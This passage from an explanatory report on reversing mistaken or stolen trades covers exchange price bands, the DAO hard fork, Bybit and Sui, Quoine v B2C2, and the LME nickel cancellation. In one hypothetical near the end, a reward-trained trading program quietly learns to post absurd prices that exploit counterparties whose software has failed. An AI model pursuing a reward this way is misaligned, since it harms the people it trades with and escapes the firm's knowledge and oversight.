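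Unlike cancellation, this kind of compensation lets the person on the other side keep her trade and her hedge, and the exchange that made the mistake pays for it. But it works only if the party at fault can afford to pay. NYSE could easily pay $5.77 million, whereas Knight needed rescuing after its own loss and could not have paid much to anyone else.

### Trading without bands

The bands operate only during regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. in New York. Outside those hours, NYSE Arca kept the older system of cancellation, with its doubled thresholds. Suppose a heavily traded stock is at $40. At 11 a.m., a 5% band prevents anyone from selling it at $35. At 8 a.m., the sale can go through, but the exchange may cancel it afterwards because it is more than 10% below the last price.

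The exchange also has more discretion outside regular hours. It can choose a different reference price because of important news, extreme volatility or a lack of buyers and sellers. The separate threshold for events involving 20 or more securities still applies. Traders therefore have less certainty when there are usually fewer of them to correct a bad price.

If a stock traded around the clock, the present bands would cover only six and a half hours of each day. Extending them would follow the committee's 2013 advice, but the committee also warned about out-of-date reference prices. Suppose a company announces news at 2 a.m. that makes its stock worth $30, an hour after the stock last traded at $40. A 10% band around $40 would block every trade near $30 until the reference price changed. A 30% band would allow those trades, but it would also allow a mistaken sale at $29 on a night with no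 news.

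## The 2016 DAO hard fork and later blockchain reversals

A stock exchange can cancel a trade because it runs the market and keeps the records, but nobody has that role on a public blockchain. When a thief took about $50 million from a fund on Ethereum in June 2016, the network's users had to decide whether to take the money back and which of them had the right to make that decision.

### How Ethereum recorded payments

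A blockchain is a shared ledger made of blocks, each listing new transactions and referring to the block before it. In 2016, computers called miners competed to add Ethereum's next block by solving a puzzle that took a lot of computation, as Kiffer, Levin and Mislove explain in *Stick a fork in it*. The winner earned 5 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the target was one new block every 14 seconds. If two versions of the ledger existed, participants followed the one that had taken more computation to produce.

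To remove an old payment, someone would have had to redo its block and every later one faster than all the other miners were adding new ones, so a payment became harder to reverse as more blocks followed it. The law sets when a bank payment becomes final, whereas finality on Ethereum depended on the cost of outpacing the other miners and on people's willingness to keep running the same software.

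Ethereum also stores programs called smart contracts, which can hold ether and pay it out automatically under conditions written into their code. Whoever runs a contract pays the miner a small fee, called gas, for each step of the computation. Without the fee, anyone could swamp the network with useless work.

Changing Ethereum's rules requires persuading people to install new software. After a soft fork, older software still accepts the new blocks, so a majority of miners can make the change. After a hard fork, older software rejects the new blocks. The old version of the ledger is abandoned if everyone upgrades, but if some people refuse, the ledger splits into two with a shared history, and anyone who owned a coin before the split then owns one on each ledger.

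### The DAO and its flaw

The DAO (short for decentralized autonomous organization) was an investment fund run by smart contracts. Jentzsch (2016) writes in *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned* that it grew out of a plan by his company, Slock.it, to raise money for internet-connected locks. The developers kept giving investors more power, until they had designed a fund without managers. Investors bought tokens with ether and could vote on which projects to pay. In four weeks they put in about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million. This was around 14% of all ether in existence and about ten times what the developers had thought possible.

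An investor who wanted to leave had to split her share off into a new contract, called a child DAO, and then go through waiting periods. Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, thought this made leaving far too difficult. In May 2016 he and two colleagues published a call for a moratorium on the fund. Sirer (2026) writes in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* that a colleague had warned as early as 2014 of the type of bug that the thief later used.

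The attack began on 17 June. Sirer compares the bug to a cash machine that hands over the money before it reduces the customer's balance. Suppose a token holder entitled to 100 ether asks to split. The contract sends 100 ether to his program and only then lowers his balance. If his program responds to the payment by asking to split again, the balance is still 100, so the contract pays a second time. The attacker repeated this until he had about 3.6 million ether. A professional audit had missed the bug, according to *Hard fork Ethereum to revert the hack of The DAO*, a petition on Change.org.

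The stolen ether went into a child DAO, which had a waiting period like any other. Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, told users the same day that the attacker could not withdraw anything for about 27 days (Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*). The slow exit that Sirer had criticized kept the ether in place while people argued about it.

To protect the investors, volunteers used the same bug to move the remaining ether into their own child DAO before anyone else could steal it. The code applied the same rules to them as to the thief.

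### Doing nothing, freezing the ether or moving it

Sirer and two students, Tjaden Hess and River Keefer, compared the options on a research blog. If Ethereum did nothing, investors would lose 30% to 100% of their money, depending on what happened to the ether the volunteers had taken (Hacking Distributed, 2016). A soft fork could freeze the stolen ether, and a hard fork could return it.

| Option | Attacker's ether | Who had to cooperate | Investors' likely recovery |
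|---|---|---|---|
| No fork | Attacker might withdraw it after the waiting period | Nobody | 0% to 70% |
| Soft fork | Frozen | A majority of miners | About 70% |
| Hard fork | Moved to a refund contract | Everyone who wanted to use the changed ledger | Nearly 100% |

The soft fork came first because it looked milder. Miners who installed it would refuse any transaction that took ether out of the DAO or its child DAOs. Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, stressed that it would not reverse any transaction and that miners could drop it later. It would also have blocked withdrawals by investors who had split off legitimately, though he proposed exempting them later. Miners voted through the limit they set on computation in each block, and those who did not update their software counted as opposed.

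Two days before the soft fork was due to start, Sirer and his students showed that it would expose the network to a cheap attack. An attacker could submit a program that performs a million pointless calculations and then, in its last line, tries to move ether out of the DAO. A miner would have to run the whole program before finding the forbidden line. Normally the sender would pay for that computation even if the program failed, but the soft fork required miners to throw out the entire transaction, including the fee. The attacker could even promise an enormous fee to get to the front of the queue without ever paying it. Miners might end up producing one nearly empty block after another.

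Reading the program first doesn't solve the problem, because its author can disguise the forbidden line. It is also mathematically impossible for a general method to work out what every possible program will do without running it. *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016), a post on Sirer's blog, added that the weakness had nothing to do with the DAO and applied to any attempt by a majority of miners to block transactions based on what those transactions do.

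In *Security Alert*, Lange (2016) advised miners to vote against the soft fork and noted that nobody could withdraw the money before 14 July anyway. The community abandoned the plan. Buterin and Sirer saw an advantage in this, because a few large mining companies could not easily censor transactions by themselves. According to Bitcoin Magazine, the bitcoin developer Paul Sztorc had separately objected that the thief could offer miners millions of dollars to process his withdrawal. Buterin doubted that they would accept, since a miner who accepted alone would lose out.

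### What the fork of 20 July changed

The hard fork's developers had drawn up a list of accounts that included the DAO, its children and related accounts. When the fork took effect at the start of block 1,920,000, the new software moved all the ether in those accounts, about 12 million, into a refund contract without any account holder's signature. *EIP-779*, the technical record of the fork (Detrio, 2017), calls this an "irregular state change" and notes that Ethereum's rules otherwise stayed the same.

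Investors could then exchange their DAO tokens through the refund contract for 1 ether per 100 tokens, as Wilcke (2016) had set out in *To fork or not to fork*. A trustee would handle the surplus and unusual cases. The old DAO contract stayed in place without its ether, and the policy did not settle what should happen to unclaimed refunds, as Sirer's blog noted in *How the Ethereum Hard Fork Can Fail* (2016).

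The fork changed who held the ether from the block where it took effect, but it left all earlier transactions in the ledger, including the attacker's. It was therefore not a rollback in the sense used here, although Fortune (2016) called it a "full rollback" and many people still describe it as one. Returning the ledger to its state before the theft would have erased nearly five weeks of everybody's payments. The fork was closer to a seizure followed by refunds, except that no court ordered it.

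Investors withdrew about 43% of the refund money within six hours, CoinDesk reported. They used only 1,188 transactions, averaging roughly 4,000 ether each, so large holders, perhaps including exchanges acting for customers, seem to have withdrawn first.

Still, the fork did not undo the trades that people had made because of the theft. The refund went to whoever held the tokens at the time, and the tokens had been trading since late May. Suppose Lena paid 100 ether for 10,000 tokens, panicked after the theft and sold them for 60. After the fork, the buyer could exchange them for 100 ether and make 40, while Lena would still have lost 40. She was in much the same position as the investors who sold Procter & Gamble shares at the bottom of the flash crash.

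### Who decided

The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network's development, did not want to be seen as ordering the fork. Wilcke wrote on its blog that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. On 15 July he announced that a vote would determine whether Geth, the Foundation's software for running Ethereum, would adopt the fork by default. Users voted through a website called CarbonVote, with one vote for each ether they held.

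Owners of about 4.5 million of the 82 million ether in existence voted, a turnout of 5.5%. They favored the fork by 87% to 13%, so the coins in support made up less than 5% of all ether. About a quarter of those coins came from a single address, more than all the opposing coins combined. Without that address, the majority would still have been about 84%.

It is hard to know what the people who didn't vote wanted. They had very little notice. DAO investors had an obvious reason to take part, but ether holders with no money in the fund might not have bothered. Votes weighted by coins also favor the rich and are easy to buy. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) presented a working method of buying votes on CarbonVote, but this isn't evidence that anyone did so in 2016.

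The bitcoin developer Peter Todd called for a coin vote in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, but he also described heavy pressure to support a fork. He quoted a request from Slock.it's account for the identity of anyone organizing the opposition.

The coin vote decided only the software's default setting. Nobody had to install the new software, and those who did could switch the fork off. According to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016), about 85% of miners were mining on the changed ledger on the first day. This is better evidence of support than the coin vote, because miners were choosing which ledger to mine with their machines. It is still imperfect, because many probably accepted the default, and a miner who disliked the fork would lose money by staying on a ledger that nobody else valued.

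### "Code is law" and the case for stopping a thief

Supporters of the fork thought a community that could stop a theft obviously should. Colony, a company that builds software for online organizations, objected to the word "bailout" and compared the fork to foiling a bank robbery. It argued that doing nothing was also a choice, and that the public would see a failure of Ethereum rather than of one contract. It conceded that it had no objective test for when a fork was justified, but suggested people would know such a case when they saw it.

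In a later post, Colony responded to fears of arbitrary power by arguing that nobody could force a hard fork on anyone else, since everyone remained free to stay on the old ledger. It expected one version to win and the other to die out.

Opponents of the fork wrote a manifesto, *The Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence*. They pointed out that the Foundation had advertised applications that would run exactly as programmed, without third-party interference. Their principle was "code is law", meaning that transactions "cannot for any reason be reversed or modified." They also argued that the fork had damaged fungibility, the property that makes one coin as good as another, because the attacker's ether was now worth less than anyone else's. Finally, they asked who could say what was right among people with different laws and customs.

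The strict version of this view implies that the attacker did nothing wrong, because the DAO's code permitted what he did. But hardly any of the investors can have meant to agree to it, and the developers plainly had not. If the law followed the same principle, Citibank would have had no claim against Revlon's lenders, since its software also carried out exactly what staff had entered.

A better argument against the fork was the precedent it would set. Alex Van de Sande, a designer at the Foundation, had worked on the soft fork and the volunteers' rescue, hoping to avoid a hard fork. He told IBTimes, in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin*, that he feared a world in which "a very wealthy minority, or a very angry majority" could take people's property. He also saw that, because of the debate, everyone now knew such a fork was possible, whether or not it went ahead.

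Sirer replied in the same article that undoing a mistake early in a system's life would set no precedent, and Buterin also thought people were exaggerating that risk. Their prediction was risky. The exchanges had at least published percentages for cancelling trades, but Ethereum had no rule about how large a loss had to be, or what had to cause it, before it could be reversed, so anyone with a sympathetic case could ask for the same treatment.

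### A second Ethereum

Both ledgers survived, contrary to Colony's prediction, because some miners kept the original going under the name Ethereum Classic. Six days after the split, Buterin (2016) confirmed in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Foundation would put its resources into the changed ledger, and that everyone who had owned ether beforehand now owned both currencies. The attacker kept his coins on Ethereum Classic.

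The old network nearly stopped at first. Kiffer and colleagues found that it lost about 90% of its nodes, the computers that take part in it, almost immediately. The difficulty of the miners' puzzle adjusts only gradually to the computing power available, so the few remaining miners faced a puzzle set for a much larger group. The average gap between blocks rose from 14 seconds to more than 1,200 and took two days to recover. Some of the miners who had left appear to have returned over the next two weeks.

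The split also created a problem for ordinary users, because a payment signed for one network was often valid on the other. The two networks had the same transaction format and the same account histories. Suppose Omar had 10 ether before the split and afterwards sends them to an exchange on the new network. Anyone can copy his signed instruction and broadcast it on Classic, which sends his 10 classic ether to the exchange too, even though he meant to spend only the ether on the new network.

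The Foundation recommended a special contract that sent a user's two kinds of coin to separate accounts, and told people to try it with a very small amount first. Users who had no part in the DAO therefore had to separate their own coins. Ethereum Classic's manifesto accused the fork's developers of deliberately leaving out a protection that would have stopped transactions on one chain from being repeated on the other. Classic added one in January 2017, about six months after the fork. Kiffer and colleagues found that people were still rebroadcasting transactions after that.

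The volunteers had to repeat their rescue on Classic, where they also controlled millions of ether. In August 2016 they sent 2.9 million classic ether to an exchange to convert into the new currency. The exchange froze most of it before returning it, and the volunteers then set up a separate refund contract on Classic.

The effect on trust is harder to measure. In October 2016 CoinDesk surveyed entrepreneurs and executives in the industry, and 63% reported no change in their use of Ethereum after the theft and the fork, while 48% said these had not harmed their view of it (CoinDesk, 2016). Of the respondents, 37% thought Ethereum was better governed than Bitcoin and 22% thought the reverse. People who had given up on the industry were presumably less likely to answer. The survey also can't separate the damage done by the theft from the damage done by the fork.

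Prices do not settle the question either. Sirer puts Classic's market value in 2026 at far less than 1% of Ethereum's, which is consistent with most people caring little about the broken promise. But Ethereum also kept the Foundation, most of the developers and the name, which could explain the gap too. Kiffer and colleagues found that the expected earnings from mining were almost identical on the two networks in the first months. This shows that miners moved to wherever the pay was better, so their choice of network is little evidence of which principle they preferred.

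Classic's later history is a stronger objection to "code is law". Anyone who controls more than half of a network's mining power can pay an exchange, withdraw another currency, and then publish a longer version of the ledger in which the payment never happened. Attackers did this to Classic in January 2019, spending about $1.1 million of coins twice. Two more attacks in August 2020 caused estimated losses of $5.6 million and $1.68 million. Classic refused on principle to reverse transactions, but their finality depended on the mining power protecting the ledger, and Classic had so few miners that thieves could reverse payments for profit.

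### Parity, Bybit and the limits of the precedent

After 2016 other people who had lost ether asked for similar help. In November 2017 a user took control of a piece of code shared by wallets from Parity, a company that also made software for running Ethereum. He then destroyed the code, apparently by accident, which froze more than 500,000 ether in the wallets, although none was stolen.

In some ways this case was easier than the DAO, because developers could have restored the missing code and every owner would have regained access without anyone else losing coins. But the proposal to do so failed in 2018, after a majority opposed it in another coin vote, and the ether remained frozen. The loss was about half a percent of all ether, compared with 14% in the DAO, so far fewer people had a personal reason to accept the risk of another split. Parity's prominence also made a rescue look like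 a favor to insiders.

A much smaller request on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, proposed changing the ledger to recover about 4 ether. In GitHub's *Modify Contract Code*, a commenter doubted that this justified adding code to every copy of the software, but he welcomed the case as a way to discuss where to draw the line. The owner may have had as good a claim as a DAO investor, but would get no help if forks were available only for losses large enough to alarm the whole network.

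In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the exchange Bybit by tricking staff into signing a transaction that gave away control of a wallet. A few prominent figures in the industry called for a rollback, but Ethereum's developers rejected the idea, mostly for practical reasons.

The ether stolen in 2016 sat in a known contract for weeks. The Bybit thieves could move theirs immediately and soon spread it over many accounts, so a list of accounts to empty would have been out of date before anyone could write, test and distribute new software. Bybit's own staff had signed the transaction, so there was also no faulty contract to distinguish the theft from ordinary payments. The only complete remedy would have been to return the whole ledger to an earlier state.

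By 2025 a rollback would have been far more destructive than in 2016. Suppose a trader sells ether on Ethereum for digital dollars an hour after the theft, exchanges them for cash at a bank and pays her rent. A rollback would return the ether to her and take the digital dollars from whoever now holds them, but her landlord would keep the cash. Similar losses across lending services, exchanges and links to other blockchains could easily have exceeded the amount stolen.

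### The Sui validators' vote

Three months later, in May 2025, the blockchain Sui took the opposite course. A thief had exploited a flaw in Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, and taken more than $200 million. Sui relies on validators, who deposit its currency for the right to approve transactions. Within hours, the validators stopped processing transactions from the thief's accounts, which trapped about $160 million. The thief had already moved the rest to Ethereum.

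This was in effect the soft fork that Ethereum had abandoned in 2016. It was safe on Sui because each transaction lists its sender and the items it will use in advance. A validator can therefore refuse a transaction without running it, so nobody can trick validators into doing unpaid work. Sirer and his students had mentioned such a format in 2016, but thought there was no time to introduce it on Ethereum and that it would complicate the system needlessly.

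The validators and the people who had deposited coins with them then voted by a large majority to move the frozen money to an account held for the victims, without the thief's signature. Cetus covered much of the remaining loss from its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation. Users recovered most of their money within weeks, and the network did not split.

But the ease of the rescue is also worrying, because a group of validators small enough to coordinate in an afternoon could freeze someone else's account under government pressure or because of a mistaken accusation. A vote weighted by wealth is a poor way to establish facts. That did not matter here because the thief's guilt was not in doubt, but it might matter in a commercial dispute between two users, where it can be unclear who is at fault.

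### Tokens with a dispute window

Both rescues depended on catching the money before it moved. In 2022 the Stanford researchers Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh proposed tokens designed to allow time for this. For a limited period after a transfer, the victim of a theft could ask a panel of judges to freeze the disputed tokens. After hearing evidence from both sides, the judges would either return or release them. After the period ended, the transfer would be final.

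The DAO's waiting period did something similar by accident, but a deliberately designed waiting period could follow published rules and apply to a theft of 4 ether as well as one of 3.6 million. The rest of the network would not have to change its software or split over the result.

Reversing a theft is difficult when the thief spends the tokens at once. Suppose he steals 100 tokens and uses 60 to buy a laptop from an honest shop. If the judges can freeze only what he still holds, the victim recovers at most 40, and thieves will learn to spend quickly. If the judges can also trace and freeze the other 60, the shop may lose both its laptop and its payment. The shop could protect itself by waiting for the dispute period to end before shipping, but a customer in a hurry would then prefer to pay in ordinary tokens. Sellers might also accept recently transferred tokens only at a discount. Tokens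 would then no longer be interchangeable, which was one of Ethereum Classic's complaints about the fork.

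## Courts and statutes on mistakes by automated traders

Thieves caused the losses at the DAO, Bybit and Cetus. When a program makes a terrible deal and no theft is involved, its user has to ask whether contract law allows them to undo it.

In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law which confirms that two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. If a shop's computer reorders stock automatically, those orders bind the shop just as if a clerk had typed them.

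Section 10 of the Act gives some relief to a person who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The Arizona State Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* enacts the rule in almost the same words. Suppose Priya wants 10 bags of cement from an automated shop but types 100. She can avoid the purchase if the shop's program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. Promptly after discovering it, she must tell the shop that she made a mistake and didn't intend to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return the cement, and she can't have used it or benefited from it.

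A confirmation screen showing "100 bags" would end this right, even if Priya clicked through without reading it. The drafters intended this. A business can't remove the right through its terms and conditions, so it has a reason to build the screen instead.

The condition about benefit is stricter than it looks. Someone who buys a market report by mistake can't undo the sale by sending the file back, because she has already had access to the information. According to the Act's official comment, a sale also stands if what the buyer received changes in value before her first chance to return it. Many mistaken purchases of shares or cryptocurrency would therefore stand.

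Section 10 also protects people from their own errors but not from their software's. If a program makes the error, the ordinary law of mistake generally applies, unless both sides agreed to use a procedure for catching errors and only one did. The side that followed the procedure can then avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. The rule for individuals would not have helped Geoffrey Fowler, because the agent that bought the eggs was his own.

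### Unexpected actions under the UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts laws that countries can choose to adopt, dealt with software errors more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, completed in July 2024. The text and official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) cover both deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way, and non-deterministic ones, including many that use AI.

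The model law treats an automated system as a tool with no will of its own. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the law attributes the system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them. The user can't avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected. But attribution only establishes whose action it was, and the legal consequences depend on other rules.

One of those rules is Article 8, which countries can leave out. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree to a different rule.

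Suppose a wholesaler's system offers 1,000 laptops, normally $800 each, for $8 each, and a retailer accepts. The wholesaler could probably cancel the sale, because any retailer should realize that the price is a mistake. If the system had offered them for $700 each, the retailer could reasonably have taken the price for a discount, and the wholesaler would lose $100,000. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly about Revlon's lenders.

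The more a user knows about an AI system's unreliability, the harder it is for her to meet the first condition by arguing that she could not have expected a particular error. A supplier's warning that its system sometimes quotes strange prices might therefore weaken her case. The guide partly addresses this by basing the test on what she could reasonably have expected of the particular action in all the circumstances, and by noting that users may not understand technical information about a system. A vague warning should not make every absurd price expected, but the article leaves that to judges.

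Some people who worked on the model law thought Article 8 was unnecessary, or even harmful if it interfered with a country's existing law of mistake. The group also considered a rule for determining what a person knows or intends when a machine acts for her, but decided against it.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the European Commission was considering whether to incorporate the UN model law or offer voluntary contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of voluntary terms, but the European Law Institute had not yet approved it as of May 2026.

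### Ether at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes between two trading programs involved Quoine, a Singapore company that ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it as a market maker, accounting for about 98% of the market-making trades. Its program set prices based on those at other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match, so the program no longer received outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. No alert went out because someone had switched off the relevant notification.

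Over the next six days, traders used up the existing orders. The exchange valued its customers' borrowed positions using the orders that remained, and on 19 April it wrongly concluded that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best available price.

The best available price was 10 bitcoin for each ether, when the normal rate was about 0.04. It came from B2C2, an English trading firm whose software usually based its prices on other people's orders. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the software, had included a fallback price so that it could keep running if there were too few orders to work from. He first set the fallback very high, then lowered it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10.

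In 13 trades on the Quoine exchange, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the normal rate, it would have received roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine had not checked whether the buyers could pay, and one of them, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account. At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown." Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took back the bitcoin, and B2C2 sued.

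### Why Quoine had no right to cancel

Quoine told users in its terms that once the platform had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible." Quoine argued that this bound only its customers, but in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) the Singapore Court of Appeal found nothing in the wording to exempt Quoine. The court also refused to read into the terms an unwritten power to cancel trades at abnormal prices, because that would have contradicted the written promise.

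The court also held that Quoine could not rely on a risk statement it had posted on its website a month before the trades. The statement warned that the system might produce an "aberrant value" and that Quoine could cancel a resulting transaction. But it read like a summary of risks, and Quoine had not told users that it changed their contract. The court added that even if the warning had been part of the contract, it would not have covered these trades, because it dealt with prices that the system had miscalculated, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly the price it was programmed to quote. On Quoine's reading, Quoine could have cancelled any trade that it thought unreasonable.

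### What the programmer knew

Quoine's other main argument was that the contracts between B2C2 and the two buyers were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably, for example by using sharp practice to exploit it.

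The majority, led by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, thought the buyers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, and they did. An English court drew the same distinction in 1871, in the case of a racehorse trainer who wanted old oats but had agreed to buy oats that turned out to be new. The court held that his own false belief about their age did not release him, even if the seller knew of it, unless the age was part of the bargain.

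The judges still considered what B2C2 had known, in case they were wrong about the nature of the mistake. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place, around midnight. Since the software could do only what its programmer, Boonen, had told it to do, the judges looked at what he knew when he wrote it. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

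The trial judge had found that he was not. Boonen wanted to keep the software running and protect the firm if something extraordinary happened. He thought a trade at 10 bitcoin unlikely and had not worked out in detail how one might happen. The trial judge called the design opportunistic but not sinister. The appeal judges said Boonen could have known of the buyers' mistake only by foreseeing "a perfect storm of events," from the failure of Quoine's program to the trades themselves.

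Quoine asked the court to imagine the two sides meeting on a trading floor just before the deal, both knowing what was happening. The majority called this artificial because the parties had chosen to let programs trade for them and had not bargained for a right to review the result first.

B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract by four votes to one, but the trial judge declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin. The price had risen so much by the time of the trial that the judge thought such an order would cause the company too much hardship. B2C2 was left with a claim for damages, to be calculated at a later hearing.

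The majority's approach makes commercial sense. Quoine caused the fault and had promised that trades were final, and letting it undo them would have made that promise less reliable for every other trader. But the test gives little help to a party whose software has failed, because that party generally has to show that somebody on the other side planned to profit from mistakes. A trade is therefore less likely to be set aside if the programmer on the other side set an outlandish price without thinking much about who might accept it than if they thought it through.

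### What the dissent would have done

Jonathan Mance, a former British Supreme Court judge who sat on the case, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He agreed that the contract gave Quoine no express power to do so, and that the mistake did not meet the strict test for making a contract void. He relied instead on the court's more flexible power to set a contract aside.

Mance thought judges should ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have concluded. She would obviously have concluded that there had been a breakdown, because B2C2 described the problem that way as soon as someone there looked. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them do not agree to accept whatever happens when they break down.

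He did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, because the trades would have been just as absurd if a mouse had chewed through the cable that supplied its prices. He weighed Quoine's fault against B2C2's windfall, which he thought might be worth millions of dollars.

Mance's approach depends on catching the error quickly. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold slightly less than a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. B2C2 did not argue that these sales should prevent a reversal, so Mance did not have to address the question. If B2C2 had sold 1,000 of the bitcoin for cash to buyers who knew nothing of the fault, a court could order it to return the remaining 2,092 and hand over the cash. But if the price had since doubled, the cash would buy back only 500 of the missing coins. Mance said a court could refuse to set a trade aside if doing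 so would harm innocent third parties. That protects third parties, but a mistaken party's chance of relief may then depend on how fast the other side's software resells.

The UN model law might also have helped the two buyers, who could hardly have expected to pay 10 bitcoin for an ether. But Article 8's second condition is that B2C2 ought to have known this, and the article does not specify whether a court should imagine someone at B2C2 watching the trades. A court that did so would probably reach the result Mance wanted. If the court should consider only what B2C2's staff could have known while they slept, the majority's result is more likely. Quoine's promise of irreversibility might also count as an agreement to a different rule.

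### When no programmer chose the price

The majority limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, and the trial judge had expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of [their] own." Suppose a firm trains a trading program by rewarding it for profits in a simulated market. The program learns to leave absurdly priced offers in a thin market, because buyers whose own software has broken down sometimes accept them. Nobody at the firm asked for this strategy or noticed it. The program then sells something worth $4,000 for $1 million.

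If the court looks at what the programmer had in mind, the sale stands, because the programmer had not thought of the strategy. A rival that deliberately wrote the same strategy into its software could lose the $1 million. Firms would then do better not to find out how their programs make money.

The 2020 judgment leaves some room to avoid this result. Under it, a court considers what the people who wrote or ran the program knew at any time up to the trade. If the firm's test records showed the absurd offers and its staff let the program continue to profit from them, the staff would have the necessary knowledge. Deliberately refusing to look at the records could also count as knowledge. A court could also ask what a reasonable firm would have discovered by testing. But the majority also required some attempt to exploit the mistake, which a merely careless firm has not made.

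Determinism is also a poor guide to whether anyone chose a program's prices. A trained system can be set to always give the same answer to the same input, and its makers may still have no idea what it will offer in an unusual market. In *Quoine*, the court could find out how the price was chosen because Boonen had typed the number 10 himself and could explain why.

A learning system also makes it harder to decide whether the party claiming a mistake made one. The majority saw no mistake about price because both programs had worked as intended. If a shop tells an AI agent to "sell the old stock sensibly" and it sells a $2,000 piano for $20, it is hard to say whether the agent worked as intended. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* cites the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent to support a contractual promise.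 This argument would release the shop from the sale, but it could also release people from ordinary bargains. If the agent had sold the piano for $1,900 and the shop later found a buyer at $2,500, the shop could cite the same vague instruction to get out of the first sale.

Mance's test avoids this problem because it depends on how the trade would look to a reasonable person, not on how the software produced it. A reasonable person would think the $20 price for the piano was a mistake, but not the $1,900 price. Mance's is the better test for learning systems, although it does not cover errors too small to be obvious. An agent that sells 10,000 items for 5% too little may cost its user more than one that sells a piano for $20.

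### Nickel on 8 March 2022

Quoine lost largely because it had promised not to cancel trades. The London Metal Exchange (LME), a market for industrial metals contracts, had kept a broad power to do so, which it used on 8 March 2022 to cancel about $12 billion of nickel trades.

The price of nickel had been rising since Russia, a large producer, invaded Ukraine in February. Several traders had sold short, most notably the Chinese producer Tsingshan. As the price rose, they had to deposit more money, called margin, to cover their losses, or buy back the nickel they had sold. Their buying pushed the price up further, which led to more demands for margin. Nickel closed at about $48,000 a tonne on 7 March. Shortly after 6 a.m. the next day it passed $100,000.

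The LME suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and announced around noon that it would cancel every nickel trade made since midnight. It argued that the market had become disorderly and that it was taking the market back to the last point when it could be confident that prices were sound. At the morning's prices, its clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, would have had to demand almost $20 billion in margin, and the LME also feared that several members would default.

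The American exchanges cancelled only trades whose prices had moved by more than a certain percentage, but the LME applied no such limit. A 30% threshold measured from the previous close would have left trades below about $62,400 in place. The LME cancelled those too, even if both sides had wanted the price they got.

Suppose a trader bought 60 tonnes on 7 March at $45,000 a tonne and sold them early the next morning at $80,000 a tonne, for a profit of $2.1 million. The cancellation left her with the 60 tonnes, which she could not sell on the LME until nickel trading resumed on 16 March. If she eventually sold at $35,000 a tonne, she lost $600,000 and was $2.7 million worse off than if her first sale had stood. Neither she nor the buyer in that first sale had made an error.

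### Two lawsuits and a fine

The hedge fund Elliott claimed about $456 million from the LME and its clearing house, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million. They argued, among other things, that the exchange had exceeded its powers and acted irrationally, and that it should have consulted them first.

The High Court in London rejected both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The LME's rules allowed it to cancel trades when it considered this appropriate. The judges were reviewing a decision by a body with public responsibilities, so they did not have to agree that cancellation was the best choice. They found it lawful because the LME had acted within its rules and for a proper purpose, and a rational exchange could have made the same decision.

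The rulings did not clear the exchange of blame for the earlier chaos. In March 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's markets regulator, fined the LME about £9.2 million for failing to prepare properly for severe market stress. This was the regulator's first fine against a British exchange. It found that the relatively junior staff on duty overnight had not been adequately trained to recognize a disorderly market and alert senior managers, and that they had suspended the exchange's automatic price bands.

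The fine, about $12 million, was less than 3% of what Elliott alone had claimed, and none of it went to the traders who had lost their profits. The New York Stock Exchange paid a penalty for its failed opening auctions and also compensated its members. An exchange has less reason to pay for controls that would make cancellations unnecessary if cancelling trades costs it little.

### Nickel trading afterwards

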